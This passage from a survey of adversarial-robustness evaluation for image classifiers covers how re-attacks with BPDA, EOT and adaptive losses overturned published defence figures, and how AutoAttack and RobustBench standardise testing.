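where E is the average over all draws and t₁ to tₙ are samples. Suppose the slope for a pixel is +3 in 40% of draws and −1 in the other 60%. The average slope is +0.6, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but a sign step based on one draw lowers it 60% of the time. The sign of an average over 30 draws is right about 96% of the time.

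BPDA also works when gradients vanish, because the attacker can replace the long computation with an approximation. The attacker can also search over a different variable. If the defence repeatedly adjusts an image until it looks natural, the attacker can search only among images the defence would leave unchanged, so no gradient through the adjustment is needed.

### Nine defences from one conference

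Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose every accepted paper that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, and tested each defence under its paper's threat model. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table lists the cases for which they give both the original figure and their own.

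| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy | After re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

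Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful slope. The defence's developers knew this and designed an attack on the encoded values. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a ramp that starts to rise at each threshold. With half the perturbation budget, their attack reduced the version without adversarial training to 1% accuracy.

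The input transformations included JPEG compression and a method that rebuilds an image from small patches of clean images. BPDA alone defeated JPEG compression, but the patch method is also random, so defeating it took both BPDA and EOT.

Random resizing and padding enlarges an image by a random amount and places it at a random position on a black background. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The developers had attacked a small fixed set of combinations and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a sample of the combinations at each step. It produced the chosen wrong label for every image, even when Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model erred ten times out of ten.

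Stochastic activation pruning, another randomised defence, switches off some of the network's units at random. The original evaluation used a single gradient step. A later attack that averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a division by near-zero numbers reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

PixelDefend uses a generative model trained on natural images to move each input towards a more probable image before classifying it. Its developers thought an attack on the whole system was impractical because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. BPDA avoids both problems by skipping the generative model in the backward pass.

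Defense-GAN was only partly broken. It searches the images a generative model can produce for the one closest to the input. Athalye and colleagues showed that some of these images are themselves adversarial, so a perfect search would leave them unchanged and the defence would fail. The actual search is imperfect and alters many of them, which accounts for part of the defence's apparent robustness. An attack with BPDA succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST, leaving an accuracy of 55%.

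The seventh paper proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, though its authors said they had not intended it as a defence. Adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with very high confidence evaded the detector, even when the attack was not designed to evade it.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then broke thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks.

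Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on thirteen defences used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr's group contacted the team behind each defence. One team didn't reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

#### k-Winners-Take-All

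This defence masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs, for instance the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, so the logits jump. The paper proposing it reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for an adversarially trained network, and 13.1% without adversarial training.

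The defence's developers ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps without restarts. They also tried adversarial examples built on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can still differ a lot internally. Such transferred examples typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

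Running PGD for 400 steps didn't solve the problem. The loss fluctuated wildly with no steady trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the logits along a random direction, they saw short plateaus separated by jumps, all within an input change of 0.1% of the brightness range. The gradient at a point reflects only the plateau around it, so it is useless for a step that crosses many plateaus.

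To smooth out the jumps in the network, the attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image at each step. EOT smooths out random choices in the same way, although this network isn't random. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16% with adversarial training and 0% without it. The attack computed two million gradients per image, far more than the original tests did, but the extra computation helped only because it was used for averaging.

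#### The Odds Are Odd

This detector assumes that random noise affects adversarial examples more than normal images. It compares how far the predicted label leads each other label, with and without noise. For a predicted label y and another label i, it computes

score = (z_y − z_i without noise) − (average of z_y − z_i with noise)

and rejects the image if any score is above a threshold. The developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Their tests included PGD combined with EOT, which is a standard choice for a random defence.

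The following invented numbers show why the standard attacks fail. Suppose the threshold is 3.

| Image | Lead without noise | Lead with noise | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 8 | 7 | 1 | accepted |
| From PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | rejected |
| From Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | rejected |

PGD increases the wrong label's lead over the other labels as far as it can, which makes the lead larger than on normal images. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops as soon as the label changes, so a little noise changes it back. Adding EOT to PGD makes the wrong label more resistant to noise, but its lead is still abnormally large.

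To evade this detector, an adversarial example needs a normal lead and normal resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues picked a normal image from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match that image's logits. The classifier always gave the wrong label, and the detector caught 17% of the attacked images, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged the logit-matching loss over the noise, the detector caught none of them, even though it rejects some normal images by mistake.

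The original test used the right method to handle randomness, but its loss did not account for what the detector measures. The break applies to classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Matching logits is harder on adversarially trained classifiers, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the detector would work with one.

#### Other cases

Two of the thirteen defences had no adaptive test. One of them compresses an image before classifying it, and its reported accuracy on MNIST was over 75% when an attacker could change 55 pixels. No defence could plausibly achieve that accuracy, because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. An existing attack on the complete system needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network.

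The other defence changes the training loss, and the resulting network produces logits as extreme as those of defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant had been enough to break distillation, but here it lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The network classifies an image by computing its features and choosing the class whose fixed target is nearest to them. An attack that moved the features directly towards each wrong class's target reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

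The accuracy under attack of an ensemble of networks based on error-correcting codes fell from 57% to under 5%. Its implementation took logarithms and exponentials that cancelled out mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing them and using the margin loss brought accuracy below 20%, and targeting each wrong label from five starting points accounted for the rest of the drop.

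No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks require manual tuning to each defence.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. A defender can use one to purify an image by adding noise to drown out the attacker's changes, removing the noise with the model, and passing the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues (2022), is the best-known version.

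Diffusion purification is difficult to attack because the added noise makes the gradients random, and the chain of steps is so long that computing the full gradient can exceed a computer's memory. BPDA, which replaces the purifier with a stand-in when computing gradients, also works poorly if the stand-in simply returns the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression barely alter normal images, while diffusion models change their structure considerably, which makes this stand-in a poor approximation of diffusion purification.

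*ADBM* (2024) judges the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and proposes PGD with the full gradient, averaged over many random draws. To fit in memory, the attack stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others as needed.

*DiffAttack* (2023) reports that purifiers that add little noise are vulnerable, partly because their gradients are easier to compute. Purifiers that add a moderate amount of noise had higher accuracy under attack, but some of that advantage may come from their gradients being harder to compute and may disappear with a better attack.

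*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests such defences in a deterministic setting, where randomness no longer protects them, and finds that they rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove adversarial changes. Whether this makes a reported figure wrong depends on the threat model. If the attacker cannot predict the random draws, as Athalye and colleagues assumed, randomness may offer some real protection, but a tester must average over enough draws to measure how much.

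Kassis and colleagues (2025) designed DiffBreak specifically to defeat diffusion purification. According to *TARO* (2026), the attack spreads smooth, low-frequency changes over the image and limits them by how similar the result looks to the original, rather than by an l-infinity or l2 budget. Diffusion models have trouble removing these changes because natural images also contain smooth variation. In *TARO*'s tests on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the robust accuracy of both DiffPure and a purifier with a single denoising step to 0.0%.

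This shows that the defences fail against changes that are meant to be hard to see. It doesn't show how much earlier robustness figures under an l-infinity limit were overstated, because the attacker is now allowed to make different changes. *TARO* also reports that its new defence is substantially more robust to DiffBreak. That result comes from the defence's developers, and many earlier defences also looked strong in their developers' tests. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises Lee and Kim (2023), who defeated DiffPure, for testing their improved version only with the attack that had broken the original.

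### A purifier that adaptive attacks did not fully break

Räber and colleagues looked for adaptive attacks on purifiers that compress and restore an image. Some compression models try to reproduce the original as exactly as possible, while others add plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to make the result look realistic. The table gives a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack they found for each type, with an attack budget of 8/255. The first row compares two related models, and each of the other rows compares two settings of the same model.

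| Compression model | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| MRIC | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 8.60% | 21.18% |

Their attacks included a version of BPDA whose stand-in for the purifier was a separate neural network trained to imitate it. This version doesn't assume that the purifier barely changes an image, and it was among the most effective attacks they tried.

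They argue that realistic detail gives some inherent robustness and that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. The figures support only the weaker claim that realistic models are harder to attack. Unless stated otherwise, their PGD ran for only ten steps. Adversarial logit pairing also looked robust until attackers used many more steps, so a longer attack could narrow the gap. Even if the gap is real, accuracies between 7% and 21% mean the models still misclassify most images under attack.

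### Spiking networks

Units in a spiking neural network output either a spike or nothing, somewhat like nerve cells. The output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and ordinary training can't adjust the network. Developers therefore train with a surrogate gradient, the slope of a smooth curve that resembles the jump, which is the same idea as BPDA.

Testers often reuse the curve from training in their attack, although it may not be the best one for finding adversarial examples. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) ran Auto-PGD with seven different curves without changing the network. The choice of curve strongly affected the attack's success, and the worst one differed between experiments. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) also found that attackers could do better by varying the curve's shape. On one network, accuracy was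 19.65% under a set of attacks with different curves and 26.51% under a rival attack.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (CVPR 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed adapting, during the attack, the smooth curve that replaces a spiking unit's jump at its threshold when gradients are computed. A steep curve resembles the jump closely but has almost no slope away from the threshold, so the gradient vanishes there. Their method adjusts the steepness to each unit's inputs and also adapts the attack's step size. They report much higher attack success rates across several types of spiking network and conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current ones.

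### Dummy classes

Even an attack with perfect gradients fails if it optimises the wrong objective. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced DUCAT, a defence that doubles the number of outputs by adding a dummy class for each real one, such as "dummy frog" for "frog". During training, normal frog images are labelled "frog" and adversarially altered ones "dummy frog". At test time the model converts "dummy frog" back to "frog", so either answer counts as correct.

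A standard attack tries to make any other logit exceed the right label's, but the dummy partner's logit can do this without causing an error. To change the final label, some other logit has to exceed both the right label's logit and its partner's. With K real classes, and y + K as the dummy partner of class y, this means

max over i not in {y, y + K} of zᵢ > max(z_y, z_{y+K})

An invented example with two real classes shows how this misleads an attack. "Standard margin" means the usual margin loss, and "corrected margin" means the left side of the condition above minus the right side.

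| Change to a frog image | Frog | Dummy frog | Truck | Dummy truck | Standard margin | Corrected margin | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 | −4 | frog |
| Change A | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −5 | frog |
| Change B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | truck |

An attack that maximises the standard margin favours change A, which does not help the attack. DUCAT encourages this outcome by training the model to send adversarial examples to the dummy partner.

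Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, instead lower both logits at once. Their loss applies a scaled cross-entropy, the MIFPE loss, to the real class with weight α and to its partner with weight 1 − α, where

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_{y+K})))

The attack therefore pushes harder against whichever of the two logits is higher. If they are equal, each gets half the weight. With c = 2, change A gives the dummy partner over 99.9% of the weight.

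They tested DUCAT on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, combining it with PGD-AT, the usual kind of adversarial training, and with two variants, MART and Consistency-AT. The last column comes from a longer version of the attack that also targets individual wrong labels.

| Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with DUCAT | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
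| MART with DUCAT | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT with DUCAT | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 58.61% to 29.52%, is for PGD-AT with DUCAT. For a model with the same name, a chart in the paper gives 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer version of DAWA. Yu, Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both pairs show a drop of about 30 percentage points, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

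The extra computation can't explain the drop, since AutoAttack took 4,900 steps and DAWA had beaten its result on this model after three. The robustness estimates from PGD and AutoAttack were within about four points of each other, but both were far too high. Agreement between attacks is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate when they all optimise the same wrong objective.

The error varied with the model. It was about 10 points for MART with DUCAT and 10 to 15 for the three CIFAR-100 models. The ranking also changed. Among the CIFAR-10 models, MART with DUCAT had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack and the highest under DAWA.

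### What the selection of cases allows one to conclude

These cases are not a sound basis for estimating the failure rate of all defences. People who re-attack a single defence, such as DiffPure or DUCAT, usually have a reason to suspect a weakness, and attempts that find none are less likely to be published.

The three larger collections are better evidence because the researchers didn't choose defences by whether the attacks succeeded. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took every paper from one ICLR conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and they report every defence they initially selected. The attacks defeated all ten detectors, six of the nine ICLR defences completely and a seventh partially, and all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues chose.

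Those results make it hard to dismiss the failures as a few careless papers. But the collections cover only 2017 to 2020 and consist mostly of new kinds of defence, whose weaknesses nobody had studied. Tramèr and colleagues also kept only one defence for each idea, so a sound method used in many papers would count only once. The failure rate among all published robustness figures, many of which come from variants of adversarial training, could therefore be much lower.

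The re-attacks don't measure the full size of the errors either. Any accuracy that remains is again an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues say they weren't trying to reduce each model's accuracy to zero.

### How adversarial training fared

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the two ICLR 2018 defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, both forms of adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. Gowal and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of the Mądry group's public CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, a small correction compared with the drops of 30 points or more elsewhere. The other defence, cascade adversarial training, had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at about half that budget, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 15%.

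A likely reason is that these models have usable gradients, so a standard attack gives a fairly accurate estimate of their robustness. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

Adding another defence to adversarial training often reduced robustness. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone, and PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained classifier. Combining k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training left almost no accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues' explanation is that if the added defence prevents the attack used during training from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them, and a stronger attack will find them later.

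Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways when it uses only l-infinity changes, and that researchers had found it difficult to apply to datasets as large as ImageNet.

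## Large-scale evaluation with a fixed set of attacks

An adaptive attack takes an expert's time for every new defence, and its result depends on the expert's skill. AutoAttack instead runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could overestimate robustness, and they suspected that testers needed a procedure that works without tuning for each defence. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

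### The four attacks

| Attack | What it uses | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | gradients | any error within the budget | one run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | gradients | an error within the budget, aiming at one wrong label at a time | nine runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | gradients | the smallest change that causes an error | nine runs of 100 steps |
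| Square Attack | outputs only | any error within the budget | one run of 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong labels with the highest logits on the unaltered image. They include every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted version, by up to 12.5 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one had five. Targeting also makes FAB practical when there are many labels, because the untargeted version needs a separate gradient for every label at each step.

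The DLR loss needs a small change for targeted runs. Suppose a model gives four labels the logits (5, 3, 2, 1), the first label is right, and the target is the third. Simply putting the target's logit into the numerator would give −(5 − 2)/(5 − 2) = −1, and the loss would stay at −1 as long as the order of the labels stayed the same. Croce and Hein therefore use

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

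where z_t is the target's logit. In the example this gives −3/3.5 = −0.86, and it rises as the target's logit rises. The formula needs at least four labels.

The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. This saves computation and still measures the worst case over all four.

### How FAB finds a small change

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, proposed, looks for the smallest change that makes the model err. The tester then compares the size of that change with the budget, so one run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. The targeted version works like this:

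1. Start at the unaltered image.
2. Treat the logits as linear around the current image, and compute the flat boundary on which the target's logit would equal the right label's.
3. Find the point on this boundary nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original, keeping all brightness values between 0 and 1.
4. Move to a weighted average of the two points, going slightly too far so as to cross the real boundary. The second point keeps the search near the original, and its weight is small when the current image is already close to the boundary.
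5. If the label is now wrong, record the image if it is the closest adversarial example so far, and move a tenth of the way back towards the original.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. At the end, search the straight line between the best adversarial example and the original for an even closer one.

Under an l-infinity limit, the distance to the flat boundary is

distance = |z_t − z_y| / (sum of the absolute slopes of z_t − z_y)

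Suppose the correct label's logit is 2 higher than the target's, and the attacker can reduce this lead by 0.3 for each level of change in one pixel and by 0.1 for each level in another. Changing both pixels reduces the lead by 0.4 per level, so the boundary is 5 levels away. If all logits are multiplied by 100, the lead becomes 200 and the reduction per level becomes 40, so the distance is still 5. Rescaling the logits therefore doesn't change FAB's result. FAB also has no step size to tune.

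The final search also uses a linear estimate. If an adversarial example lies 6 levels from the original and has a margin of +0.5, and the original has a margin of −2, the margin should reach zero a fifth of the way back, 4.8 levels from the original. FAB checks the label at that point, then replaces one end of the line between the two images with it. It does this three times.

FAB can't work without informative gradients, however. On the defence by Xiao and colleagues, it was the attack that broke no image at all.

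### How Square Attack works without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search, which proposes a random change and keeps it only if it helps. Under an l-infinity limit, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by the full budget at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set the change in the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
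3. Run the model on the new image. Keep the new square if the margin loss has risen, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label is wrong or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

With a limit of 5,000 queries, the area of the squares halves after 5, 25, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 queries. If the squares start at 10% of the area of a CIFAR-10 image, they shrink from 10 × 10 pixels to 7 × 7 after the first halving and to a single pixel by the end. Large early squares serve the same purpose as large early steps in Auto-PGD.

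Andriushchenko and colleagues chose these shapes because convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are especially sensitive to stripes and to patches of uniform change. They also found that successful l-infinity attacks usually change almost every value by the full budget, so the search considers only such changes. Their theory gives little assurance about the result, because it shows only that, for smooth functions, random search eventually reaches a point where the slope is close to zero. That point need not be the maximum, and the proof makes an assumption that the square-shaped changes don't directly satisfy.

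### Results on 49 published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, mostly from recent papers at leading conferences. They measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the developers had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with much less computation.

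The median drop was about four points. Most published figures were only slightly too high, but about a quarter were badly wrong. This sample is larger than the collections of re-attacks and includes many ordinary variants of adversarial training, so it is better evidence of how common large errors were. But it covers only papers up to 2020, and only models that Croce and Hein could obtain or retrain. Some teams had tested on a subset of the images, so sampling error could explain some of the smallest differences.

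The errors changed the ranking of defences. Among CIFAR-10 models tested at a budget of 8/255, the highest published robust accuracy was 68.7%, for a model by Zhang and Xu. AutoAttack lowered it to 36.45%, while Mądry and colleagues' model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on models with random components. They averaged gradients over 20 draws and left out FAB, because the inputs it produces are so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo the misclassification. Accuracy was below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

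A model by Pang and colleagues (2020) is an extreme case of how much the choice of attack matters. It classified 93.52% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its published robust accuracy was 31.4%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 89.48%, Square Attack lowered it to 35.82%, and FAB and targeted DLR each lowered it to 0%. A tester who ran only the first attack would have wrongly ranked the model among the most robust for CIFAR-10.

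Each of the four attacks did badly on at least one model. For each attack, the table shows the case where it fell furthest behind the best single attack.

| Attack | Model | Accuracy under this attack | Accuracy under the best attack | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Pang et al. | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 points |
| Square Attack | Chan et al. | 71.43% | 0.53% | 70.9 points |
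| Targeted FAB | Xiao et al. | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Xiao et al. | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 points |

Targeted DLR was the most reliable attack, with a shortfall always under 12 points, but not always the strongest. On all nine MNIST models, Square Attack matched or beat every gradient-based attack, by up to 5.6 points. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under all four together.

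### RobustBench

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to new models as they appear. Bunzel calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Earlier competitions ended at a fixed deadline, and the RobustML website collected claims about defences but relied on outsiders to test them. Croce and colleagues found that outsiders did this too rarely, so they run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves.

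A new entry needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained model with the maintainers. Developers who run AutoAttack themselves can get a temporary entry without sharing the model, but the leaderboard marks it as unverified. RobustBench also excludes three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradients are zero, for example because they round their inputs. BPDA can attack them, but it is hard to standardise.
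- Models with random components, for which even the definition of robust accuracy differs.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through the optimisation is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard, and plan to relax them once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded kinds of defence. Until then, AutoAttack's good record on RobustBench is not evidence that it works on those defences.

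If another attack gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows it in a separate column for the best known value. Most of these corrections were tiny at first. The top model in 2021 had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its developers added a MultiTargeted attack. For the model by Xiao and colleagues, however, 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result.

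The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 has risen slowly since then. It reached 71.07% in 2023, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised it to 73.71% by training a large network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 survey reaches 75.28%. The gain since 2021 is about nine points, and AutoAttack lowered each of the 13 most overstated published figures by more than that.

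### Defences that a fixed test misses

Developers know which attacks AutoAttack contains, so they can, even unintentionally, build a defence that defeats only those attacks. The dummy-class defence DUCAT is an example. It seems to satisfy all three of RobustBench's rules, since it has usable gradients, gives the same answer every time and solves no optimisation problem. DUCAT would probably not trigger the warning either, because Square Attack also raises the ordinary margin loss, so the dummy classes misdirect it as they do the gradient attacks.

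Croce and colleagues expect some overadaptation to AutoAttack and ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. This depends on volunteers, and RobustML had already had too few. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness for a new kind of defence than for another variant of adversarial training.

### Detectable changes and larger images

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. According to the paper, it changes images so much that even simple detectors recognise almost all of the altered images, so it would rarely succeed in practice. The paper also reports that AutoAttack, unlike other methods, becomes less effective as image resolution increases.

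The first point is weak if the attacker knows about the detector. AutoAttack is not designed to evade detection, and all ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested failed against attacks designed to evade them. The second point matters more for measurement, because an attack that is weaker on large images gives a looser upper bound on robustness there. RobustBench's early l-infinity leaderboards also consisted mostly of results on small images, with 63 entries for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet.

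Newer results offer mixed support for the point about resolution. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) compared AutoAttack with larger sets of attacks on models not used to design those sets. On five ImageNet models under an l-infinity limit, AutoAttack gave the lower accuracy every time, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Under an l2 limit, it gave the higher accuracy, by up to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on ImageNet. The budgets and models also differed between the two datasets, so resolution may not explain the difference in results.

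Some researchers avoid AutoAttack because it can leave models' accuracy too low to compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, used FGSM and PGD as its main tests because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Weaker attacks separate such models, but the differences may only reflect how easily a weak attack succeeds. In two of the study's comparisons, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

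### Whether all four attacks are necessary

For many models, a single attack measures robustness almost as well as the four in AutoAttack. In Croce and Hein's results, targeted DLR alone came within 0.1 points of the full AutoAttack on 15 of 28 CIFAR-10 models under an l-infinity limit, and it matched AutoAttack on all six models under an l2 limit. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss usually give a robust accuracy only about one point higher than AutoAttack does, with much less compute. They used this attack to compare the many models they trained.

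However, the other attacks matter most on unusual models. Without them, measured accuracy would have been 13.8 points higher on the model by Xiao and colleagues, 4.3 points higher on one by Wang and Zhang, and 0.8 to 5.6 points higher on eight of the nine MNIST models. FAB was the best single attack on five CIFAR-10 models. A tester doesn't know in advance whether the other attacks will matter on a new model, so dropping an attack is safer when comparing similar models than when testing a new idea.

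A small difference between attacks can also be misleading if researchers developed all of them on the same models. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the three best attacks on record in 2021 differed by at most 0.07 points. Croce and colleagues warn that attacks may have overfitted to this model because so many people had tested attacks on it.

### One budget or a whole curve

A leaderboard that uses a single budget can hide large differences between models. If d is the size of the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an image, robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with d > ε. Plotting this share against ε gives a curve, and the curves of two models can cross, so their ranking can depend on ε.

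Suppose the smallest successful changes to five images are 5, 9, 9, 10 and 10 brightness levels for model A, and 2, 4, 12, 14 and 16 levels for model B.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 levels | 100% | 80% |
| 8 levels | 80% | 60% |
| 11 levels | 0% | 60% |

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models. Under an l2 limit, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. Under an l-infinity limit, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. But they report only one pair of models whose l-infinity curves crossed at a budget above the standard one, so most of the ranking changes under that limit probably occur at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy affects the ranking more. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also studies how comparisons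 change as the budget grows, and tries to characterise a model's fragility from quantities already produced by a test that takes little compute.

AutoAttack has to run again for every budget. Scionis and colleagues instead use attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest successful change. They ran seven such attacks, some with restarts and targeted runs, and kept the smallest change that any of them found for each image. An automatic procedure then selected smaller sets of attacks that approximate the resulting curve with at most 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as a query. They score a set of attacks by

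score = (A₀ · ε₀ − area under the set's curve) / (A₀ · ε₀ − area under the full pool's curve)

where A₀ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the full pool breaks every image. A score of 100% means that the smaller set did as well as the whole pool. The score can't reveal adversarial examples that every attack in the pool missed.

On 13 models not used in the selection, the sets with 12,000 queries scored an average of 99.57% under an l-infinity limit. AutoAttack averaged 99.23%, using linear interpolation between its ten budgets. The table compares the two at the standard budgets. The l1 limit caps the sum of all changes.

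| Limit | Models on which the new set matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack is thus still slightly stronger in the setting that researchers use most. It also used at most 6,691 queries per image there, and only 192 on a model where it quickly succeeded on every image. But its l2 accuracy figures can be several points too high. On one ImageNet model, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set of attacks.

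Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to save time. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so a tester can reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. This comparison holds for their set of attacks but doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because a different attack could lower that model's curve further.

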